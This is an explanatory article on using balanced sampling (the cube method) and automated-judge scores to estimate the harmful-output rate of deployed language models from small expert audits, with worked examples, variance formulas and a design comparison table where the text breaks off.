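# Balanced sampling for human audits of AI outputs: does balancing on automated-judge scores make harmful-output rates more precise?

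## Estimating a harmful-output rate from a small human audit

Balanced sampling is a technique from survey statistics. It draws a sample at random, but only from those samples whose weighted totals match known totals for the whole population. For example, a survey office that knows how many employees every firm has can require the weighted employee counts of the sampled firms to add up to the total for all firms. Companies that run large language models want to know what share of their logged outputs is harmful. Human experts give the verdict that counts, but they can review only a small part of the log. An automated judge, usually another language model prompted with a written policy, can score every output cheaply. The question is whether balancing the experts' sample on the judge's scores gives a more precise estimate of the harmful share.

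### The log, the label and the rate

Take a fixed log of $N$ outputs. Each output $k$ has a label $y_k$, which is 1 if expert reviewers would call the output harmful and 0 if they would not. The label stays hidden until someone does the review. Each output also has a judge score $s_k$, a number for how likely the output is to be harmful, and the team has this score for all $N$ outputs. A score above a chosen threshold is a flag. The budget covers $n$ reviews, with $n$ much smaller than $N$, and the outputs that the team picks at random for review are the audit sample. The target is the harmful-output rate,

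$$\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k .$$

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, start from the same arrangement, with correct answers in place of harmful ones.

The label is defined as the experts' verdict, but experts can disagree. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses to serious mental health situations, and their agreement with one another ranged from 71% to 77%. A team therefore needs a rule for settling disputes before it starts. It can then treat the settled human label as the truth, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does.

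The estimated rate also applies only to the log that was sampled, so even an accurate estimate for March can be a poor one for April. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked weekly misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT traffic and found that they often varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next.

In a hypothetical log of 100,000 outputs, 1,000 are harmful, so $\theta$ is 1%. The team can review 2,000 outputs. The judge flags 1,500 outputs, of which 800 are harmful.

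| | Harmful | Not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 700 | 1,500 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 98,300 | 98,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The team sees only the right-hand column. The other 200 harmful outputs are among the 98,500 unflagged ones, about one in every 490. The total number of outputs is realistic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used a judge built on GPT-5 to grade model responses in roughly 100,000 conversations against 19 categories of bad behaviour.

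### Why the share of flags is not the rate

The estimate that takes the least work is the share of outputs that the judge flags. Here that share is 1.5%, while the true rate is 1%. The estimate is too high because the judge wrongly flags 700 harmless outputs and misses 200 harmful ones. More scoring can't correct this, because the judge has already scored every output.

Lee and colleagues give the general formula. Write $q_1$ for the judge's sensitivity (the share of harmful outputs that it flags, here 0.8) and $q_0$ for its specificity (the share of harmless outputs that it leaves alone, here about 0.993). The expected share of flags is then

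$$E[\hat p] = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0).$$

The last term is the share of outputs the judge would flag if none were harmful, which is 0.7% for this judge. False alarms and misses cancel only when $\theta$ equals $(1-q_0)/(2-q_0-q_1)$, or 3.4% for this judge. At any lower rate, the share of flagged outputs overstates the harmful-output rate. It also understates relative changes in that rate. If a safety fix halves the true rate from 1% to 0.5% and the judge's error rates stay the same, the flagged share falls by only about a quarter, from 1.5% to 1.1%.

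False flags distort the estimated rate more when the harm is rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Pinterest uses to measure how often its users see forbidden content. It shows that when 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a labeller that wrongly flags 0.1% of allowed content produces about as many false detections as true ones. OpenAI compares the problem to medical testing, where even a very accurate test for a disease that affects one in 10,000 people can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

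High accuracy doesn't show that a judge is good at detecting harmful outputs either. The judge in the example classifies 99.1% of the log correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would classify 99.0% correctly. Choi and colleagues give the same warning about judges that accept nearly every answer from a model that is usually correct.

If a team knew $q_0$ and $q_1$, it could solve the formula for $\theta$. But estimating them takes human labels, so the team still needs the experts' sample. As Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, a small human-labelled set gives a high-variance estimate on its own, while a large judge-labelled set gives a biased one.

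### Why reading the top scores fails too

For finding harmful outputs, sending the experts those the judge scored highest works well. They would find 800 harmful outputs by reading the 1,500 flagged ones, but only about 20 by reading 2,000 chosen at random.

The experts judged 800 of the 1,500 outputs they read harmful, but that 53% is not an estimate of the rate in the full log. Penn State's course text *Unequal Probability Sampling* shows the same mistake with firms. If large firms are sampled more often than small ones, the plain average number of job openings comes out too high. Dividing the 800 by all 100,000 outputs gives 0.8%, which is only a lower limit. Choi and colleagues derive bounds for what a set of revealed labels establishes with no further assumptions. Here the bounds are 0.8% and 99.3%, because the 98,500 unread outputs could all be harmless or all harmful. A rate of 99.3%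 is implausible, but the only reason to rule it out is trust in the judge's low scores, which the audit was supposed to check.

Those bounds also apply to a random sample. If experts read 2,000 outputs drawn at random and find 20 harmful ones, the labels alone are consistent with a harmful-output rate anywhere from 0.02% to 98.02%. But random sampling gives each possible sample a known probability, so we can calculate how often the estimate will be far from the true rate.

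### The random audit and its error

A sampling design is a list of all the samples that the team might draw, with a probability for each. Tillé and Wilhelm (2016), in *Probability Sampling Designs*, build the theory from there. The inclusion probability $\pi_k$ is the chance, fixed before the draw, that output $k$ enters the audit sample: add up the probabilities of all the samples that contain it. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which dates from 1952, weights each sampled output by one over its inclusion probability. For a rate, with $S$ as the audit sample, it is

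$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k \in S} \frac{y_k}{\pi_k}.$$

An output with a one-in-fifty chance of selection counts as fifty outputs if it is selected. In general, output $k$ contributes $y_k/\pi_k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and zero otherwise, so its expected contribution is exactly $y_k$. This holds only if every $\pi_k$ is above zero. Reading only the top-scoring outputs violates that condition because outputs below the cut-off have no chance of selection, and weighting cannot correct for their absence.

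Bias, variance and standard error measure how good such an estimate is. All three describe how the estimates would behave if we drew the sample many times from the same log. Bias is the difference between the average of the estimates and the true rate. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is in percentage points, like the rate itself. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator has zero bias, so its expected squared error equals its variance.

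The plainest design is simple random sampling, in which every set of $n$ outputs is equally likely. Every inclusion probability is then $n/N$, here 0.02, and the estimator reduces to the share of harmful outputs in the sample. Lecture notes from the University of Maryland, *Stat 440 Topics & Equations for Lecture on Conf Intervals for Proportions* (2025), give its exact variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \theta(1-\theta)\,\frac{N}{N-1}\left(\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{N}\right).$$

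With $\theta = 0.01$, $n = 2{,}000$ and $N = 100{,}000$, the standard error is 0.22 percentage points. The audit finds 20 harmful outputs on average, but it could easily find 15 or 25, which would give estimates of 0.75% or 1.25%. This is too imprecise to be much use to a team that wants to know whether a fix moved the rate from 1% to 0.8%. Halving the standard error by sampling more outputs would take about 7,500 reviews instead of 2,000.

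The random audit's estimate is still better than the share of outputs flagged, which has no sampling error but is 0.5 percentage points too high. The audit's typical error would be that large only if the team cut it to about 400 reviews. The team also has a formula for the audit's error, but it can't tell from the flags alone how wrong they are.

Inclusion probabilities need not be equal. Suppose the experts read all 1,500 flagged outputs and spend the last 500 reviews on a random draw from the other 98,500. A flagged output then has weight 1 and an unflagged one has weight 197. On average, the 500 reviews catch one of the 200 missed harmful outputs. The estimate is 0.8% if they catch none, 1.0% if they catch one, and 1.2% if they catch two. The estimator is again unbiased, even though about 40% of the outputs the experts read are harmful, compared with 1% of the log. This is why Tillé and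 Wilhelm object to the popular idea that a sample must be "representative", a scale copy of the population. The standard error is 0.20 points, hardly better than before, because so few reviews go to unflagged outputs that each harmful one found adds about 0.2 points to the estimate. Moving some reviews from the flagged outputs to the rest would reduce the standard error.

### How rare the events are

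A harmful-output rate of 1% is high for a deployed chatbot. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT appeared for 0.15% of weekly users and in 0.03% of messages. These figures measure how often the occasion for one kind of harm arises, not how often the model causes harm, since a person in distress may get a good reply. OpenAI adds that at such low rates, small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly.

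Williams and colleagues, also at OpenAI, do count outputs. For GPT-5.4 in March 2026, they report 110.2 cases of disallowed sexual content per 100,000 assistant turns, 63.4 of harassment and 3.7 of unsafe help with self-harm. The most common of their 20 categories, stating as fact something the model's own reasoning treats as untrue, had a rate of 322.3, or about 0.3%. A GPT-5 grader assigned these labels, not people, so the rates are shares of turns flagged and may include the grader's errors. If the rates are accurate, a simple random audit of 2,000 turns would find on average about two cases of disallowed sexual content and one of harassment, and more than nine in ten such audits would find no unsafe help with self-harm.

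The same limit applies to the judge's scores, but at a much lower rate. Sheahan and Carroll note that 100,000 scored conversations have a 95% chance of including at least one instance of an event whose true rate is 0.003%. For 2,000 expert reviews to have the same chance, the true rate must be 0.15%, fifty times higher. Below that rate, an audit of this size can easily find no harmful outputs even when the log contains many.

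### What the scores could still do

So a team can't replace human labels with the judge's scores or simply use the scores to choose which outputs to label, but the scores may still be useful. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats human ratings as the quantity of interest and the judge's ratings as auxiliary measurements, and argues that even a judge that agrees only modestly with human raters can reduce the number of human reviews needed.

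The running example suggests that this may be possible when the team draws the sample. A simple random sample of 2,000 contains 30 flagged outputs on average, but about one sample in twenty has fewer than 20 or more than 40. Because flagged outputs are much more likely to be harmful, samples with 40 of them give an estimate of about 1.27% on average, and samples with 20 give about 0.73%. The team can count the flagged outputs before the experts start reading, so it can see whether the sample has too many or too few.

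Rejecting lopsided samples by hand and redrawing would change the inclusion probabilities on which the estimator depends. Balanced sampling, usually done with an algorithm called the cube method, avoids lopsided samples while keeping the probabilities the team set. It doesn't control which of the 30 or so flagged outputs turn out to be harmful, or how many of the 200 harmful outputs the judge missed end up in the sample. With that much still left to chance, it is unclear whether balancing on the judge's scores improves the sample enough to matter.

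## How the cube method draws a balanced sample

A balancing variable is a quantity $x_k$ that the team knows for every output in the log, such as the judge score. An audit sample $S$ is balanced on it if

$$\sum_{k \in S} \frac{x_k}{\pi_k} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} x_k .$$

The left side is the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the log's total, and the right side is the total itself. So the estimator that the team will later apply to the experts' labels is exact for the scores. With $p$ balancing variables there are $p$ such equations, and a balanced sample satisfies all of them. Balancing helps more with the labels when the scores predict them well.

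### Two familiar designs as special cases

Suppose first that $x_k = \pi_k$. Each sampled output then adds 1 to the left side, so the left side equals the sample size. The right side is the sum of the inclusion probabilities, $n$. Balancing on the inclusion probability therefore fixes the sample size at $n$.

Now let $x_k$ be 1 for flagged outputs and 0 for the rest. In the running example every inclusion probability is 0.02, so each flagged output in the sample adds 50 to the left side. The right side is 1,500, so the sample must contain exactly 30 flagged outputs. If the size is also fixed at 2,000, the other 1,970 are unflagged. This is stratified sampling, which divides the log into groups and samples a fixed number from each. *Efficient balanced sampling* (Deville and Tillé, 2004), which introduced the cube method, lists both designs as special cases of balanced sampling.

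A team balancing on a single flag doesn't need the cube method, because it can draw 30 outputs at random from the flagged ones and 1,970 from the rest. But judge scores are numeric, and grouping them into ranges loses some information. Balancing on the score itself, with equal inclusion probabilities, makes the average score in the sample match the average in the log.

Stratification is also difficult with several groupings. Ten languages, five products and a flag make 100 cells, and there are only 30 reviews for the 50 flagged cells. Balanced sampling can match the 17 totals (one per language, one per product, and one each for flagged and unflagged outputs) without needing a review in every cell. Deville and Tillé describe this use for business surveys, where the groups are industries and regions.

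### From hand-picked districts to rejected samples

Statisticians wanted balanced samples long before they had a good way to draw them at random. In the late 1920s Italy was about to destroy the original sheets of its 1921 census, and two statisticians, Gini and Galvani, had to choose about 15% of them to keep. According to *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934), they decided to keep all the sheets from 29 of the 214 districts. They calculated that 29 districts drawn at random would have only about an 8% chance of matching the national mean income to within 1.5%, so they picked the districts by hand.

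The sample matched the country closely on the seven variables they had used as controls. On most other variables the match was very poor, according to *Corrado Gini, a pioneer in balanced sampling and inequality theory* (Langel and Tillé, 2011). Nobody could calculate how reliable the sample was, either, because chance had played no part in choosing it. The statistician Frank Yates made that objection, but he thought a sample could be both balanced and random. He proposed drawing a random sample, then drawing more units one at a time and swapping each one in if it improved the balance.

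Rejective sampling is a simpler relative of this idea. It draws whole samples at random until one is balanced enough, which can greatly shift the inclusion probabilities. For example, suppose experts can review two of six outputs, which have scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. Each output should have a one-in-three chance of being selected. The scores add up to 1.8, so a balanced pair has a total of 0.6. If the team redraws until the total is within 0.1 of that, only four of the fifteen pairs qualify, and none contains the output that scored 0.8. If that output is the only harmful one, every audit will estimate a harmful-output rate of zero. Widening the tolerance to 0.2 gives that output a one-in-seven chance, less than half the one-in-three chance used in the estimator.

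Chauvet, Haziza and Lesage (2016), in *Examining some aspects of balanced sampling in surveys*, give the resulting bias. Write $p_k$ for the intended inclusion probability and $\pi_k$ for the actual one after rejection. For a rate, the bias is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\pi_k - p_k}{p_k}\, y_k .$$

They expect the largest distortions for units whose balancing variable is far above average, because most samples containing such a unit fail the test. In an audit, those units are the outputs most likely to be harmful. A team could correct the weights if it knew the actual probabilities, but Tillé and Wilhelm explain that computing those probabilities seems intractable for anything more complex than a fixed sample size.

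It is less clear how much this distortion matters in practice. It shrinks as the sample grows, and the six-output example is extreme. With a single flag and equal probabilities, there is no distortion if the team accepts only samples with exactly 30 flagged outputs, since every flagged output then has the same 30-in-1,500 chance. About 7% of simple random samples meet that condition, so the team wouldn't need many redraws. Fuller (2009), in *Some design properties of a rejective sampling procedure*, also proved that in large samples a regression estimator, which adjusts the estimate with the balancing variables after the draw, has the same mean and variance with or without rejection. Tillé (2011), in *Ten years of balanced sampling with the cube method*, cites simulations by Legg and Yu in which Fuller's procedure and the cube method performed equally well. Chauvet and colleagues reply that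 Fuller's estimator can still be biased in samples of limited size, especially if some units have extreme values and the relationship between labels and balancing variables isn't linear. The cube method keeps the intended probabilities exactly, so the plain Horvitz-Thompson estimator is unbiased at any sample size.

The team could also keep them by listing every possible sample and solving for a set of probabilities that gives only well-balanced samples a chance of being drawn. That works for very small populations, but the number of ways to choose 2,000 outputs from 100,000 has more than 4,000 digits.

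### The flight phase

The cube method represents a sample from $N$ outputs as a list of $N$ ones and zeros, with a 1 for each output in the sample. For three outputs, the eight possible lists are the corners of an ordinary cube. The corner (1, 0, 1), for example, is the sample containing the first and third outputs. For $N$ outputs, the lists are the corners of an $N$-dimensional cube. The list of inclusion probabilities is a point inside the same cube, for instance (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) if the experts will review two outputs out of three.

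The points in the cube that satisfy the balancing equations form a flat slice. If the only requirement is that the sample has two outputs out of three, the slice is a triangle whose corners are the three possible pairs. The starting point always lies in the slice, because replacing the ones and zeros with $\pi_k$ gives $\sum (x_k/\pi_k)\,\pi_k = \sum x_k$. The algorithm moves from there to a corner of the cube, staying in the slice for as long as it can. Its moves must also keep its average position unchanged, so an output that starts at 0.02 has exactly a 2% chance of ending at 1.

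Deville and Tillé call the first part the flight phase. It repeats three steps:

1. Choose a direction $u$ that stays inside the slice, so that $\sum x_k u_k / \pi_k = 0$ for every balancing variable. Set $u_k = 0$ for outputs that have already reached 0 or 1.
2. Work out how far the point can travel before some output reaches 0 or 1. Call this distance $\lambda_1$ going forwards along $u$ and $\lambda_2$ going backwards.
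3. Go forwards with probability $\lambda_2/(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$, and otherwise backwards. The longer move is the less likely one, so the average displacement is zero.

Each round permanently includes or excludes at least one output. A direction must satisfy $p$ equations, with one unknown for each undecided output, so one always exists while at least $p+1$ outputs are undecided. The phase ends when no direction is left, which leaves at most $p$ outputs undecided.

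For example, suppose outputs A, B, C and D have scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The experts will review two of them, each output has probability 1/2, and the team balances on sample size and score. The four scores add up to 1, so the scores in a balanced pair must add up to 0.5. Start at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and take the direction (1, −1, −1, 1). Its entries add up to zero, which keeps the sample size at two, and $0.1 - 0.2 - 0.3 + 0.4 = 0$, which keeps the score total at 0.5. Moving forwards by 0.5 gives (1, 0, 0, 1), which selects A and D, and moving backwards by 0.5 gives (0, 1, 1, 0), which selects B and C. The two steps are the same length, so each pair is chosen with probability 1/2. Both pairs are exactly balanced, and the draw ends after one round.

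### The landing phase, and samples that can't balance

If the scores were instead 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, an example adapted from Tillé, a balanced pair would need a total of 0.35. No pair has that total because every score is a multiple of 0.1. Tillé calls this the rounding problem. Satisfying the equations may require including a fraction of an output, but the experts must read either the whole output or none of it.

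The flight phase can still take one step. The direction (2, −2, −1, 1) keeps both the size and the score total, and a quarter-step forward or backward along it, chosen with equal chance, leads to (1, 0, 0.25, 0.75) or (0, 1, 0.75, 0.25). In the first case, A is in the sample, B is out, and C and D are undecided. To keep the size at two, any increase in D needs an equal decrease in C, but that would change the score total. With two equations and only two undecided outputs, the point can't move any further.

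The landing phase decides which of the remaining outputs to include, giving up some balance without changing any output's inclusion probability. Here it keeps the sample size at two, so it takes either D, with probability 0.75, or C, with probability 0.25. Counting both outcomes of the first coin toss, the procedure gives the following chances.

| Pair | Probability with the cube method | Probability in a simple random sample | Score total (target 0.35) |
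|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | 3/8 | 1/6 | 0.4 |
| B, C | 3/8 | 1/6 | 0.3 |
| A, C | 1/8 | 1/6 | 0.2 |
| B, D | 1/8 | 1/6 | 0.5 |
| A, B | 0 | 1/6 | 0.1 |
| C, D | 0 | 1/6 | 0.6 |

Each output still appears in exactly half of the draws. The two most lopsided pairs are never drawn, and the typical (root-mean-square) error in the score total is 0.09, compared with 0.17 for simple random sampling. A coin toss between the first two pairs would do better, with an error of at most 0.05. The cube method doesn't find that design because the landing phase chooses only among ways of finishing the sample from where the flight phase stopped.

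In larger problems, there are two standard methods for the landing phase. With $q$ outputs undecided, there are $2^q$ ways to complete the sample. Linear programming can choose probabilities for these completions that minimise the expected imbalance while keeping each output's current chance of selection. Costa and Merly-Alpa note in *Balanced Sampling* (2017), a guide from the French statistical office, that 19 undecided units already allow about 500,000 completions. The other method is to drop a balancing variable, resume the flight phase with one equation fewer, and repeat until every output is settled. The team has to rank the variables beforehand so that the least important is dropped first. Tillé suggests switching to this second method at about 20 variables. An audit that balances on sample size and one or two judge scores has far fewer, so it can use linear programming.

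Even when a balanced sample exists, there may be no design that keeps the inclusion probabilities and is balanced every time. In the six-output example, the outputs scoring 0.2 and 0.4 add up to the target of 0.6. But the output scoring 0.8 must appear in a third of all draws, and any pair containing it totals at least 0.8, so at least a third of draws must miss the target. The cube method keeps the inclusion probabilities and accepts approximate balance in such cases, whereas rejective sampling changes the probabilities to keep the balance exact.

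### How close the balance is

The imbalance comes only from the few outputs that the flight phase leaves undecided, so it has a firm upper limit. Deville and Tillé derive the limit for a sample of fixed size. When all inclusion probabilities are equal, it becomes

$$\left|\,\bar{x}_S - \bar{x}\,\right| \le \frac{p-1}{n}\,\max_k \left|x_k - \bar{x}\right| ,$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the balancing variable in the sample and $\bar{x}$ is its average in the log. The sample size counts as one of the $p$ variables. For a judge score between 0 and 1 and 2,000 reviews, the sample's average score is therefore within 0.0005 of the log's. If the score is simply the flag, this means that the number of flagged outputs is never off by a whole output. In a simple random sample it is typically off by five.

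In general, the relative error in a balanced total is of order $p/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ for simple random sampling. Quadrupling the number of reviews therefore divides the error by four with balancing, but only by two with simple random sampling. Deville and Tillé's demonstration used 100 units with the values 1 to 100 and samples of 25. The standard error of the sample mean was 5.02 under simple random sampling and 1.17 with the cube method, below the formula's limit of 1.98.

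The guarantee weakens as the largest value of $x_k$ grows. *Revisiting Randomization with the Cube Method* (Davezies, Hollard and Vergara Merino, 2024) uses the algorithm to assign people to treatment and control groups. It proves the $p/n$ rate for variables with a fixed range and weaker rates for variables that can take extreme values. A team that converts its judge's probabilities to log-odds, which have no upper limit, could lose some of the precision that the 0-to-1 scale provides. Very small inclusion probabilities also weaken the guarantee, because its general version depends on $x_k/\pi_k$.

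Chauvet and colleagues show that the landing phase also adds variance to the final estimate. The added variance can be noticeable when there are many balancing variables relative to the sample size. With two variables and 2,000 reviews, it should be negligible for a common flag.

### What the draw requires

The original version of the algorithm needed up to $N^2$ operations, and its first public implementation could handle 50,000 units. Chauvet and Tillé published a faster version in 2006. According to *Enhanced Cube Implementation For Highly Stratified Population* (Jauslin, Eustache and Tillé, 2021), each round of this version works on only $p+1$ undecided units, just enough to guarantee a direction, and leaves the rest of the list unchanged. The computing time is then proportional to $N p^2$, the length of the log times the square of the number of balancing variables. Tillé considers populations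 of several million feasible, so a log of 100,000 outputs is not too large. Free packages in the programming language R take the inclusion probabilities and a table of the balancing variables as inputs.

The fast version works through the log in order, so the order can affect which combinations of outputs are possible. Tillé and Wilhelm suggest shuffling the log first, which makes the draw more random.

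The table has to be complete before the draw, so the judge must score all 100,000 outputs before the experts read any. If the team later switches to a better judge, the sample stays balanced on the old scores and may not be balanced on the new ones.

### Flags too rare to balance

A guarantee that the sample count will miss its target by less than one output is nearly worthless when the target is below one, though it is excellent when the target is 30. Suppose the judge has a separate flag for unsafe advice on self-harm and applies it to 20 of the 100,000 outputs. At an inclusion probability of 0.02, the sample should contain 0.4 of them. Tillé notes that when a group's expected count isn't a whole number, the cube method rounds it up or down. In this case, the sample contains one flagged output 40% of the time and none 60% of the time. With weights of 50, the estimated number of flagged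 outputs is therefore either 50 or 0, while the true number is 20.

Simple random sampling isn't much worse for the rare flag. It draws no outputs with that flag about 67% of the time, one about 27% of the time, and occasionally two or more. Balancing reduces the standard error of the count from 0.63 to 0.49 for the rare flag, and from 5.4 to zero for the general flag. The $p/n$ rule doesn't reflect this difference because it describes what happens as samples grow. A flag's relative error depends on the expected number of flagged outputs in the sample, so 2,000 reviews is still a small sample for a flag with an expected count of 0.4.

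Stratification has the same problem, and Deville and Tillé point out that for separate groups the cube method reproduces the usual solution, which is to randomly round the sample size in each group. Adding more rare flags doesn't help, because each one adds another equation and possibly another undecided output. A judge with 19 categories, like Sheahan and Carroll's, could supply 19 such flags.

Pooling the category flags into one is better. If each of the 19 categories has 20 flagged outputs and none overlap, the combined flag covers 380 outputs and the sample should contain 7.6 of them. The cube method then draws seven or eight, while a simple random sample would typically be off by almost three. Pooling balances only the combined count, so a particular category can still be missing from the sample. If one category matters enough, the team can set the inclusion probability of its 20 flagged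 outputs to 1. Reading all of them takes 1% of the review budget and removes the rounding error for that flag.

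## What sampling theory predicts for the variance

How much balancing improves the estimated rate depends on how much of the variation in the experts' labels the judge's scores can explain.

### What balancing removes

Write each label as a linear function of the balancing variable plus a residual:

$$y_k = a + b\,x_k + e_k .$$

This assumes nothing about the labels. The residual $e_k$ is whatever $a + b x_k$ leaves unexplained, so the equation holds for any $a$ and $b$, even though a label can only be 0 or 1. Putting it into the Horvitz-Thompson estimator splits the error of the estimated rate into three parts:

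$$\hat\theta-\theta=\frac{a}{N}\left(\sum_{k\in S}\frac{1}{\pi_k}-N\right)+\frac{b}{N}\left(\sum_{k\in S}\frac{x_k}{\pi_k}-\sum_{k=1}^{N}x_k\right)+\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{k\in S}\frac{e_k}{\pi_k}-\sum_{k=1}^{N}e_k\right).$$

The bracket after $b$ is the imbalance in $x$, which is zero in a balanced sample. The bracket after $a$ is the gap between the sum of the sampling weights and the size of the log. A fixed sample size makes this gap zero if the inclusion probabilities are equal. If they are unequal, the team also has to balance on a constant, a variable that equals 1 for every output. Tillé lists balancing on a constant as a special case of balanced sampling. When both brackets are zero, only the residuals contribute to the error.

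How large their contribution is depends on how often each pair of outputs enters the sample together, and for the cube method nobody can calculate this exactly. Costa and Merly-Alpa give an approximation which, for a rate, is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1-\pi_k}{\pi_k}\,e_k^2 ,$$

with $a$ and $b$ chosen by least squares. It assumes that the balance is exact and that the draw is otherwise as random as possible. Tillé reports that formulas of this kind held up in simulations on many kinds of balanced sample.

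With equal inclusion probabilities, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx(1-R^2)\;\theta(1-\theta)\left(\frac1n-\frac1N\right),$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the labels that the balancing variables explain. Everything after $(1-R^2)$ is the variance of a simple random sample, apart from a factor of $N/(N-1)$ that is practically 1. So balancing cuts the variance by the share $R^2$. For a yes/no flag, $R^2$ is the squared correlation between flag and label.

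In the running example, the best prediction for a flagged output is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, 0.533. For an unflagged output it is 0.002. The squared distances of the 100,000 labels from their overall average of 0.01 add up to 990. Their squared distances from these two predictions add up to 573, with 373 from the flagged outputs and 200 from the unflagged ones. The flag therefore explains 42% of the variance. Balancing on it lowers the standard error from 0.220 to 0.168 percentage points, and a simple random audit would need about 3,400 reviews to reach the same standard error.

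With equal probabilities, $R^2$ is also the largest share of the variance that balancing can remove, however good the algorithm. Hasler, Eustache and Tillé (2026), in *In Search of the Most Balanced Sampling Design*, searched for designs with better balance than the cube method's. On simulated populations of 200 and 500 units, they cut the average imbalance by more than three quarters. But with one or two balancing variables and 2,000 reviews, the cube method's imbalance is already close to zero, and reducing it further would not change the residuals.

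### How good the flag has to be

For a flag, $R^2$ has a simple form. Let $P$ be the share of flagged outputs that are harmful and $M$ the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful. With $q_1$ and $q_0$ again the judge's sensitivity and specificity,

$$R^2=(q_0+q_1-1)\,(P-M).$$

When harm is rare and the judge flags few harmless outputs, $R^2$ is close to $q_1P$, where $q_1$ is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags and $P$ is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful. In the example, $q_1P$ is 0.8 × 0.533, or 43%, and the exact $R^2$ is 42%. Balancing alone halves the standard error when $R^2$ is 75%, for example when $q_1$ and $P$ are both about 87%.

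Balancing improves precision less when harm is rarer, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose only 100 of the 100,000 outputs are harmful. The judge then flags 80 harmful outputs and about 706 harmless ones, so about one in ten flagged outputs is harmful. $R^2$ falls to 8%, and balancing lowers the standard error by 4%.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* derives the same factor for an estimator that adds the judge's ratings after the experts have finished. As the pool of judge ratings grows, the number of human reviews needed falls towards, but not below, $1-R^2$ times the original number. If the ratings explain 80% of the variance, a study that would need 100 human reviews without the judge needs 33 when the judge rates 200 items and 25 when it rates 400. If they explain 10%, it needs 95 and 92 respectively. In the running example, a balanced audit of about 1,170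 outputs would be as precise as a simple random audit of 2,000.

### Which outputs to read more often

So far every output has had the same chance of review. The team could reduce the variance by changing that, because the variance formula multiplies each squared residual by $(1-\pi_k)/\pi_k$. A large residual therefore adds less to the variance if the output has a high inclusion probability.

The team can't know individual residuals in advance, but it may know how large they typically are at a given score. Tillé and Wilhelm treat the residuals as independent random quantities with standard deviations $\sigma_k$. For a balanced sample, the expected variance is then

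$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1-\pi_k}{\pi_k}\,\sigma_k^2 .$$

Raising $\pi_k$ slightly reduces this sum at a rate proportional to $\sigma_k^2/\pi_k^2$. If that rate is higher for one output than for another, the team can lower the variance by shifting some inclusion probability from one to the other. At the best design the rates are all equal, which means that $\pi_k$ is proportional to $\sigma_k$:

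$$\pi_k=\frac{n\,\sigma_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma_j}.$$

If this exceeds 1 for some outputs, the team reads all of those and recalculates it for the rest. According to *Toward design-based inference for data integration* (2026), Isaki and Fuller established the rule in 1982. It extends Neyman's 1934 rule for groups, in which each group's sample size is proportional to its population size times its standard deviation.

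A judge is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the outputs it scores 0.3 are harmful. Among outputs that such a judge scores $s$, the label is 1 with probability $s$ and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$. This is 0.5 for a score of 0.5, about 0.1 for a score of 0.01 and about 0.03 for a score of 0.001. The rule therefore gives the highest inclusion probabilities to outputs scored near 0.5, rather than to those most likely to be harmful. An output scored 0.99 gets the same inclusion probability as one scored 0.01, because the experts' verdict is equally predictable for both.

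The rule also favors high-scoring outputs much less than sampling in proportion to the score does. An output scored 0.5 is 500 times as likely to be harmful as one scored 0.001, but its inclusion probability should be only 16 times as high. In the running example, sampling in proportion to each group's harmful share would reproduce the earlier design of all 1,500 flagged outputs and only 500 others, which was barely better than a simple random audit.

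Under the optimal rule, the experts would instead read about 289 flagged outputs and 1,711 unflagged ones. The standard deviation of the label is 0.499 among flagged outputs and 0.045 among unflagged ones, so each flagged output should be 11 times as likely to be sampled. The sample still contains more unflagged outputs because there are 66 times as many of them.

### The four designs compared

The next table gives the theoretical results for 2,000 reviews in the running example. "Independent draws" means that the team decides separately whether to review each output, using that output's own inclusion probability, so the sample size and the number of flagged outputs in it both vary. This is a realistic alternative to balancing because several recent methods for choosing which data to label work this way, as Skalnes and Oberst (2026) point out in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*.

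| Design | Flagged outputs read, on average | Variance of the estimated rate | Standard error (percentage points) | Reviews a simple random audit would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 30 | 4.85 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.220 | 2,000 |
| Equal probabilities, balanced on the flag | 30 | 2.81 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.168 | 3,400 |
| Optimal probabilities, independent draws | 289 | 1.47 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.121 | 6,300 |
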